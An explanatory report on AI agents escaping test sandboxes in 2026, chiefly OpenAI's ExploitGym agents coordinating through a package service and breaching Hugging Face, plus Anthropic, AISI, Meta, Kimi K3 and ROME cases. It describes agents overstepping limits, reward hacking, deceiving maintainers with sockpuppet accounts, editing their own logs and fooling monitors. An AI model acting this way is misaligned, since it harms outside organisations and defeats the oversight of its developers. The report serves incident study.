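In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep offline got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to do either. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and many of them looked for ways to cheat.

Hugging Face published a disclosure of the incident in July and a longer timeline later, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The main outside study is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

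### Thousands of agents, one package service

OpenAI meant the agents in these tests to work alone and offline, but many of them could reach the same internal package service. The service was a copy of JFrog's Artifactory software.

Artifactory was therefore responsible for two barriers. It had to fetch packages for the agents and nothing else, and it had to serve thousands of agents without letting them communicate. METR understood that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. An agent could look through the stored files, see what other agents had fetched, and leave something for them to find.

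Contact between agents matters because it spreads rare successes. Suppose each of 20,000 isolated agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting online. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%, but on average only two do. If a successful agent can post its method where the others will read it, all of them may get online. Testing a single agent in a sandbox would not reveal this effect.

### Notes between agents

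*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, and dates the start of the training run to 7 May. The trouble began on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using material behind several Google Drive links. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set it an impossible task.

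The agent kept trying for a long time and eventually attempted server-side request forgery on the package service. This type of attack gets a server to make a request the attacker can't make directly. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. OpenAI later found that agents had written a file there as early as 20 April.

On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that its environment lacked. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the package service asking for a copy, though it thought a reply was unlikely. The next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. They didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files.

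By 26 May the request forgery worked, and agents used information from the notes to reach the internet through the package service. OpenAI's table of events gives both 26 May and 4 June for the first request to a destination the agents chose, so the exact date of unrestricted access is unclear. Also on 26 May, in an unrelated project, the agents that misused their filtered web access to write to Hugging Face set up a relay there. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the relay to the July intrusion.

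Around this time an internal OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access and an agent using the message board, but the training runs continued. According to Willison, on 11 June OpenAI started training another experimental model, which it described as "highly persistent". This model later did most of the damage. OpenAI never planned to release it, and trained it while both the message board and the route to the internet were available.

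### The alert, the shutdown and the restart

On 26 June, agents attempting ExploitGym used a flaw in how the package service renewed login tokens to gain administrator rights over it. They created administrator accounts for themselves and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the service.

The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks which services on a network will respond. Staff traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the package service to leave messages for each other and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

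OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. It was possibly given because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so signs of an attack are normal during a run. But the agents' assigned targets were test programs, and the package service was part of the barrier that kept the agents offline. The responders already had enough information to tell an attack on that service from the assigned task. This was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the intrusion, which began two weeks later.

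The agents kept control of the service for another week, until their activity overloaded it late on 4 July. On 5 July responders investigated, found the unauthorised accounts and add-ons, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They blocked the vulnerable functions, stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, and brought up a rebuilt copy early on 6 July. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

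These were sensible repairs for a server that somebody had broken into, but the new copy ran the same product, still had internet access, and was still open to agents that had good reason to look for another flaw. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. An agent first succeeded just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, when it loaded a public bug-tracking page.

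JFrog's product still had many undiscovered flaws. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes for a later version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Fixing each flaw only after agents had used it was unlikely to keep the agents offline.

### The message board returns

After the restart, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets that let them run for days. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack used the persistent internal model. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that ran here without cyber classifiers.

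Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the assigned flaw can't be turned into an attack. Agents stuck on these tasks searched for ways to cheat, and several discovered that the package service would let them create folders. One of them spent about seven hours on its task and on testing the service before it realised that a folder's name could carry a message. Late on 8 July, it posted a request for help, which started what became the agents' main message board. A smaller board had already existed for about five hours. METR counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages in the three hours after the first message.

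The agents soon began giving each other assignments, setting up mailboxes and sending requests to wait while one of them used a shared resource. The next morning, a new agent joined with a much larger budget and the same task as the agent that had started the board. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the new agent then issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

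METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have. For example, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others information. But the agents did not always coordinate well. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that another was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. METR describes an agent that announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

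On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. The second was the agent that got past the outbound network controls through the package service. Agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left accessible without a login. This gave them a machine with ordinary internet access, which they used as a base for what followed.

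By then some agents suspected that Hugging Face held material about ExploitGym or a closely related benchmark. On 10 July one of these agents found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. OpenAI says 14 of the credentials worked, while METR describes the agent finding two working ones.

### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

Early on Saturday 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. This exposed files, including more credentials, from a server that ran the live service. Another agent repeated the attack and shared it on the board, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in.

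Shortly after 16:00 UTC, an agent used a second flaw to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server. According to OpenAI, the agents went in less than 13 hours from controlling one process to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process ended their runs. The attack had therefore lost most of its coordinators a day and a half before Hugging Face shut it down, and we don't know how far it would have gone if they had kept running.

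The remaining agents joined Hugging Face's private network with a stolen key and copied source code. On 13 July they changed a private code project and opened a draft pull request, which started an automated job, but the change never reached released software. Hugging Face cut off their access that day.

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reconstructs about 17,600 actions from logs recovered from the agents' outside base. The timeline refers throughout to "the agent", and only OpenAI's records could show that hundreds of separate runs were involved.

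The 700 agents are not 700 independent pieces of evidence about how the models behave, because most used the same model and they read each other's messages. METR found that of 533 agents already active on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. These agents had already spent hours cheating together and were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would attack a stranger's systems if it were working alone.

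*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) similarly argues that the case is a single event, in which OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the safeguards, and that it can't be used to estimate how often such incidents occur.

### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers or processes that handled datasets. They obtained credentials for its cloud accounts, databases, code and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code projects. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or the related benchmark. They also read operational records of search queries.

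Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and its released software was clean. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data. The agents had taken over one Modal customer's application, but Modal's platform stayed secure.

In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two.

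Some of these reassurances cover less than they seem to. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised software release doesn't mean the agents couldn't change anything. They did change a private code project. The five datasets are only the customer content, and the agents also took internal code and credentials.

Accounts conflict over whether the agents got the answers they wanted. OpenAI said on 21 July that the models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. METR studied the agents' reasoning and concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how ExploitGym would score them. Angulo and colleagues treat the matter as disputed.

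The two versions may be partly compatible, since an agent could download a file of solutions while looking for clues about scoring. METR's account of the motive has better support, because OpenAI wrote its first statement only a day after connecting the two investigations. OpenAI later said the whole effort had not improved the agents' scores.

### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but that the company didn't know which model the system used. The company also promised to improve its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The attack had run over a weekend, which may have slowed the company's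 response.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The investigators instead ran the downloadable model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. OpenAI's agents had run without this kind of filter during the attack, so for a while the safeguards hindered only the defenders.

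On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet suspect its own agents, some of which were still active in its research systems.

A monitoring tool finally exposed the agents at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when it flagged unusual account activity linked to the package service. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Much of the damage inside OpenAI happened in the five and a half hours between. According to OpenAI's table of events, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys in that time, took full control of a machine that ran the package service, and used their access to reach further into the cluster.

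On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two because an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. The two companies realised they were investigating the same attack, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

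That first statement left out a lot. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident. OpenAI promised a technical report, which appeared about a month later.

### Why recognition took eight weeks

OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face eight weeks after the first internet access on 26 May. During that time, OpenAI staff came across important parts of the problem at least three times, but each group seems to have known only some of the facts.

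The team in late May saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access, and the responders of 27 June also learned of the board. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered. They dealt with a compromised server and let the tests resume. If they had known that for six weeks agents had been sharing ways to get online, they would have had a strong reason to cut off agents' access to the package service entirely.

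Part of the difficulty was deciding which team was responsible. The security team handles overloaded servers and researchers normally handle odd behaviour during training, but here the odd behaviour had caused the overload. OpenAI acknowledged that such events don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed.

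OpenAI was also not using its best tool for spotting the behaviour: monitors that examine a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flag signs of trouble. Before the incident, these monitors covered many of OpenAI's major training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. That left general security tools, which react to things like port sweeps and unusual account activity. Staff can easily attribute such signals to the test itself when it involves hacking. Much of the attack on Hugging Face also came from the machine at Modal, outside OpenAI's network.

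OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the test favours the monitors, which OpenAI had improved using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. Staff had an alert and a largely correct diagnosis on 27 June, with two weeks to spare, and the breach still happened.

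### What the outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood Research had much better access than outsiders usually get. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts with full chains of thought and the contents of the main message board. They could question OpenAI's researchers and ask for more data. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood had only six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They could read only a small part themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found these agents unreliable and too ready to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One summary, for instance, didn't make clear that a code change submitted with stolen credentials was malicious and deceptive.

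GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR was using one of the models under investigation to help investigate. METR found no case where the model had lied, but wasn't confident of being able to tell.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all of the data came from 7 July or later, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the package service was rebuilt. The investigation did not cover the training runs of May and June or the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. METR did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or response worked. It also did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report or see the report before publication.

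The answer to the central question about detection therefore depends on OpenAI's account of its own conduct, including the team that noticed the message board in May, the decision of 27 June and what its leaders knew on 5 July. OpenAI itself hired CrowdStrike, the security firm brought in to help validate its key findings. However, OpenAI had little reason to invent details that reflect badly on it, so the greater risk is that it left something out.

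The investigators couldn't run the internal model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant METR couldn't give the model the same task under different conditions, for example without a message board, to see what changed. The transcripts show what the agents did and what they wrote about it, but are much weaker evidence of what caused the behaviour.

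OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It withheld some numbers and details of how it trained the internal model, and allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of original reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

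The records have small gaps. METR estimates that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board for 7 to 13 July, and some of the rest was lost when containers reset. Some agents also altered parts of the records of their own actions, but the only cases METR found were small, obvious tests. These problems cast little doubt on the overall scale of the incident, because METR could trace nearly all of a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that had sent them. They matter more for the accounts of individual agents, some of which METR took from its analysis agents' summaries and could not fully check.

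## Reports from other tests and training runs

OpenAI made its first statement about the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. This led Anthropic to check its own tests, and it found that its models had got online during some that should have kept them offline. By early August OpenAI, Meta and the AI Security Institute had also reported agents acting against outsiders during tests. In these cases somebody had left a connection open by mistake or supplied one on purpose, so the agents didn't have to defeat a working barrier.

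### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic began on 23 July with 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations. It found signs of internet access the same day and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs and three organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

Anthropic relied on an AI agent for this search because there were so many transcripts. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

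Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to hacking, training runs and the logs of helper agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

The second search found all four known incidents, which gives a rough idea of how good it was. Assuming it detected each incident independently, a search that missed half of all incidents would find all four only 6% of the time ($0.5^4$), but one that missed a fifth would still do so 41% of the time ($0.8^4$). So the search probably catches most incidents of this kind but could still have missed some. It may also be worse than this suggests, since the staff who designed it already knew what these four looked like.

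### Seven runs against real systems

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag tasks that Irregular had built. In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access and did not limit where they could look for the hidden string. In each run, a single agent actively worked for about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had switched off the cyber classifiers, but the models had their normal safety training.

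In its July report, Anthropic considered the incident with Claude Opus 4.7 the most serious in its effects. The model's task was to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. A real company with a nearly identical name had a live website, and in four runs the model attacked that company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it worked on the intended target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company. It then downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account. In all four runs, the model recognised at some point that the system was real but continued.

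Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI so that the fictional company would install it. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that routinely install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's scanner exposed its own credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. The run timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

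The checks on opening accounts slowed this attack considerably but didn't stop it. Mythos 5 had settled on its plan by about its 70th action and didn't publish the package until after about 1,400. It spent most of this long session trying to get past the checks, looking for an email provider that PyPI would accept, hunting for a phone number and trying to get money to pay for one. Such checks were a weak point for the models tested on RepliBench.

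In the third incident, an internal research model lost its target when the exercise machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the target by scanning roughly 9,000 other machines. It assumed some nearby machines were other competitors' targets, tried to enter several and got into one, where it downloaded files and left a script for controlling the machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

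The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. It tried again seven times during the run. Meanwhile, it entered an outsider's machine, gained administrator access with a password it found there, and collected more credentials. It also changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

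In all four incidents, a path to the internet was open, but it wasn't always a direct connection. Opus 4.7's container could connect to the internet directly. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found inside the exercise, and the internal model went through the machines it was supposed to attack, which were online. These indirect routes took some skill, but finding credentials and entering machines was the assigned task.

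### One testing partner, several developers

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also broken into a real website during a test by Irregular. The circumstances were almost the same as in the Opus 4.7 incident. The model had been told it was offline, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and the model exploited a basic flaw. It also found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's data, although its audit was still under way.

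Meta confirmed a similar case the next day. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes a statement in which Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access. In the part of the statement that Willison reproduces, Meta says the model then exploited a security flaw in another company's systems. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and the test as a capture-the-flag task. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a single unnamed source who said the model had made changes to the company's internal systems.

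Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that all the reports after Anthropic's first one concern the same issue in a single test scenario, which measured whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular normally checks that an invented company name isn't in use, but it overlooked a little-known domain, which models from several customers then attacked. On the site it entered, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind.

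So the Opus 4.7, OpenAI and Meta cases may mostly involve the same poorly protected website. Irregular's explanation doesn't cover Anthropic's other three incidents, which came from different scenarios. But those also took place in Irregular's environments, so each developer's announcement isn't necessarily evidence of a separate failure of containment.

Models from different companies made the same mistake, which also makes the behaviour harder to blame on one developer's training. Irregular argues that little can be learned from the incident about any particular model, because the site lacked common protections and most leading models could exploit it easily. That is a good reason not to treat the break-in as evidence of unusual skill, but it doesn't explain why a few runs led to an attack on a real site when the vast majority stayed inside the simulation.

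Irregular also says its instructions gave the model the target's internal addresses. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that the prompts didn't limit where the model could look. Still, a careful human tester given those addresses would probably have asked before attacking a website at a different address.

### Granted access at the AI Security Institute

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, so in its incident the agents misused access they were allowed to have. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran seven models on an existing cyber range and a new one to compare the two. Agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden string. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. These limits strengthen the judgement that the agents overstepped, even though AISI hadn't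 told them how they could use the internet.

AISI attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5. Most of the 17 were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public GitHub project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. Willison reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical paper of the agent's actions over about 34 hours. The agent proposed the change, emailed both of the project's maintainers under false names, sent files, and posted a bug report with a hidden instruction for other people's coding agents.

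When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong, and timed the message so that the two accounts wouldn't seem coordinated. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code tested it in an isolated environment, which the agent was briefly able to access. If that person had run the code on an ordinary computer, the agent could have gained access to it.

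One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol took its two actions in a single run. In the first, it reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside network services. In the second, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, though there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it. AISI considered neither action necessary for the task.

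Unlike Anthropic, AISI noticed the problem while the runs were still going. On 28 July, its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days. The team found it through general security monitoring, and nobody was watching the agents themselves as they worked.

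### Why the rates cannot be compared

One of the ten affected runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine used Mythos 5. The figures below compare these runs with those from Anthropic's first search.

| Tests | Affected runs | Total runs | Rate | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 20.9% | Any action outside the scope of the test |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 2.9% | Any action outside the scope of the test |
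| Anthropic's first search, all Claude models | 6 | 141,006 | 0.004% | Entry into a real organisation's systems |

AISI's rate for Mythos 5 is almost 5,000 times Anthropic's rate of about one run in 23,500. This difference does not show that Mythos 5 behaved thousands of times worse at AISI, or that Anthropic's tests were thousands of times safer.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of denominator. Every AISI run had internet access, while Anthropic counted runs in which it believed Claude could have got online, including any in which Claude had no working connection or no reason to use one. If Claude had both a working connection and a reason to use it in only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, the rate would be 0.6%, and if in only 100, it would be 6%.

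Anthropic's second search gives a rate of seven affected runs in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. This is roughly 3,000 times lower than the rate from the first search, although the models' known conduct had become slightly worse. The rate fell because the larger total includes huge numbers of training episodes and helper-agent logs in which such an incident was unlikely. Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations" is hard to interpret because it also depends on which runs are counted.

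AISI and Anthropic also counted different kinds of behaviour. AISI included actions such as registering an account with an outside service, which Anthropic's search would not have treated as an incident of the same severity. AISI's totals would probably have been much smaller if it had counted only entry into other people's systems. AISI's experts could examine 122 runs with automated scans and manual reading, while Anthropic had to leave most of the reading to an AI system.

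The tests had little in common. AISI repeated one difficult challenge with recent models, while Anthropic's total covers many evaluations and several generations of Claude. A mistake in some of AISI's prompts also led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. A model that can solve its task quickly has little reason to search the internet for another target.

Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are easier to compare with each other because they took the same test. If both models had been equally likely to overstep and the runs had been independent, the chance that Sol would account for at most one of the ten affected runs would be about 1.7%. This suggests a real difference between the models, but the evidence may be weaker than the calculation implies because the runs were not independent. Agents found and reused what earlier agents had left behind, so one unusually active Mythos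 5 agent may have led others to misbehave.

The other five models took no recorded unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. This is mildly reassuring, but an average of about nine runs per model is too few to rule out a substantial rate of such actions. A model that takes them in one run out of ten would have about a 39% chance of taking none in nine independent runs.

A useful comparison would give several models the same tasks, connection and limits, and count the same actions. Anthropic has since rerun parts of its incidents with several models, though in simulated environments.

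### Kimi K3, ROME and DeepSeek

On 6 August Frontier Security, an American security firm, reported that Kimi K3 had got out of a test sandbox. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which lets anyone download it. Frontier Security ran the test itself, using Inspect, AISI's free testing software. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* describes the environment as one that AISI had developed, and The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) calls it a British government sandbox, but neither description means that the model escaped from AISI.

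The model checked its network settings and found that it could reach GitHub. It then downloaded the benchmark's public files and read the solutions, according to Forkast. The model cheated on the test through another connection that was already open, without attacking anyone.

Frontier Security and AISI disagree about who was responsible for the sandbox's internet access. 量子位's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026) reports that Frontier Security had used Inspect's default sandbox. AISI called the firm's claims inaccurate and irresponsible, and said that users have to configure the software themselves and that it publishes guidance for this. Both accounts of the settings could be true. A default that allows some connections is reasonable if the guidance makes this clear, but a tester who doesn't check the guidance may wrongly believe that the sandbox is offline.

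Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, took the episode as a sign that Kimi K3 lacks guardrails that other advanced models have. The episode alone can't establish that, because it doesn't show whether other models with the same access to GitHub would also have taken the answers. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which gives some reason to think they might.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba team on an agent model named ROME, describes an earlier case from a training run. After security alerts about traffic from the team's training servers, staff first suspected an ordinary break-in or a bad network setting. When they compared the times of the alerts with the training records, they found that the agent's own commands had caused the traffic. Without being instructed to do either, the agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and used the team's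 processors to mine cryptocurrency.

The ROME case is the closest to an open path, since a firewall flagged the traffic but at least one outbound connection worked. The mining resembles what Omohundro's chess robot might do, although an agent in a training episode has no obvious use for money. The case is still useful because it happened during training on ordinary tasks, while the other agents were taking hacking tests.

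DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has described agents seeking answers outside their sandboxes. An agent that looks for a way out hasn't necessarily gained access, so this account is better evidence of what agents try to do than of what they can do.

### The cases by type of access

| Case | Type of access | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Open path | Copied a real company's user data and deleted an account |
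| Claude Mythos 5 at Anthropic | Open path, through credentials found in the exercise | Malicious package ran on 15 systems, and the model entered one firm's database |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Open path, through machines in the exercise | Entered one outside system and downloaded files |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Open path | Entered an outsider's machine and read one person's information |
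| OpenAI model tested by Irregular | Open path | Entered and operated a real website |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Open path | Entered a company's systems |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Misused permission | Tried without success to deceive real people, and briefly had access to a stranger's test environment |
| Kimi K3 | Open path, with responsibility in dispute | Read public solutions |
| ROME | Probably an open path | Connected to an outside machine and mined cryptocurrency |

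In none of these cases did an agent clearly break through a barrier, so OpenAI's July incident remains the main example of agents getting out of a sandbox without being told to. Once online, some agents kept attacking after recognising that a system was real, while one stopped.

### What developers' own reports can miss

A developer's report of its own incident is good evidence that the incident happened, because the company has little reason to invent an embarrassing story. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check that case. For the other incidents, readers depend much more on what the company chose to report and how it interpreted the events.

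Which incidents become public depends heavily on which developers search their records. Anthropic searched its own only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Victims can't be relied on to report intrusions, since the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't detected them. A developer may have nothing to report only because it has never searched its transcripts.

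Automated searches can also miss a case because of what the model wrote. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, itself a language model, treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The second search did find this incident again, but a search that reads a model's explanations may be least reliable when the model has explained away serious harm.

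First reports are often wrong in important ways. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the simulation, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure. By September it thought it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said about itself, and attributed part of the behaviour to recklessness and biased reading of the evidence. It also corrected smaller facts, such as how many neighbouring systems the internal model had entered.

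Outside investigators can help interpret incidents, but they can study only the records that a developer or tester has kept. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access, for an initial eight weeks, to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI also plans a review by METR.

The reports also come mostly from one unusual kind of test. Nearly all the agents had instructions to attack something, ran without cyber classifiers and worked for many hours, often on a task that had become impossible. Developers check hacking tests most closely because they expect problems there. Agents doing office work or ordinary programming may exceed their permissions less often, but a search aimed at hacking tests can't show whether they do.

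## Why the models kept going

Most runs in the same tests never touched an outsider's systems, so an open connection doesn't by itself explain the attacks. Investigators have considered five explanations: faulty equipment and instructions, reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designer didn't intend), learned persistence, a false belief that the world was simulated, and disregard for harm. Several can apply to the same run.

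The explanations differ in what would have stopped the model. If it kept going because the task was broken, a solvable task or a permitted way to give up should have stopped it. Clear evidence that the target was real should stop a model that had believed otherwise, but not one that disregarded harm. If the behaviour came from training, models trained differently should act differently in the same situation.

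### Tasks with no solution

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Impossibility doesn't fully explain this ratio, because unsolved tasks kept agents working longer, which gave them more time to find the board.

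Anthropic's internal research model had searched for other machines after its target shut down. To see whether an option to quit would change this, staff reran that part of the test with an added instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty. The model stopped every time within four steps of finding the target gone. When staff restarted it from a later point, where it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten steps only 40% of the time.

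Some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly, including in runs without the misleading prompt, so impossible tasks don't explain every case. Other possible factors AISI listed were the agents' persistence, the open internet connection, the lack of live monitoring, and the absence of any instruction against misusing the internet or manipulating people. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that AISI's technical report also lists the disabled safeguards as a possible factor. A commenter on Schneier's post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* quotes the prompt as telling agents "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". Most of these conditions also held in the 112 runs where AISI found nothing wrong, so they made the conduct possible, and perhaps more likely,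 but did not guarantee it.

### What training had rewarded

Some of the best evidence for reward hacking comes from OpenAI's training records. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, which it then copied. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface didn't allow this. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. Both agents received a reward, which tends to reinforce such behaviour.

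According to OpenAI, cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the Hugging Face attack. In one of those runs, agents also probed their surroundings for weaknesses increasingly often. Some learned to leave each other messages in shared systems, and training reinforced that too. OpenAI thinks this habit came from training with an official tool for cooperation between agents.

The timing is consistent with training having caused the attack, but these trends can't show that it did, because OpenAI has no otherwise identical model that never received such rewards. Anthropic made a closer comparison by simulating a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The flaws were easy to exploit, so that the test would measure willingness more than skill, and there was no honest way to complete the task. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus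 4.8 that staff had deliberately trained to reward-hack did so in 38% of runs. This is good evidence that such training can produce an attack of this kind, though the experiment involved a different company's model and no real victim.

OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. It is hard to tell whether persistence explains the second finding, because a longer run also gives an agent more chances to find the board, even if its willingness to use it stays the same.

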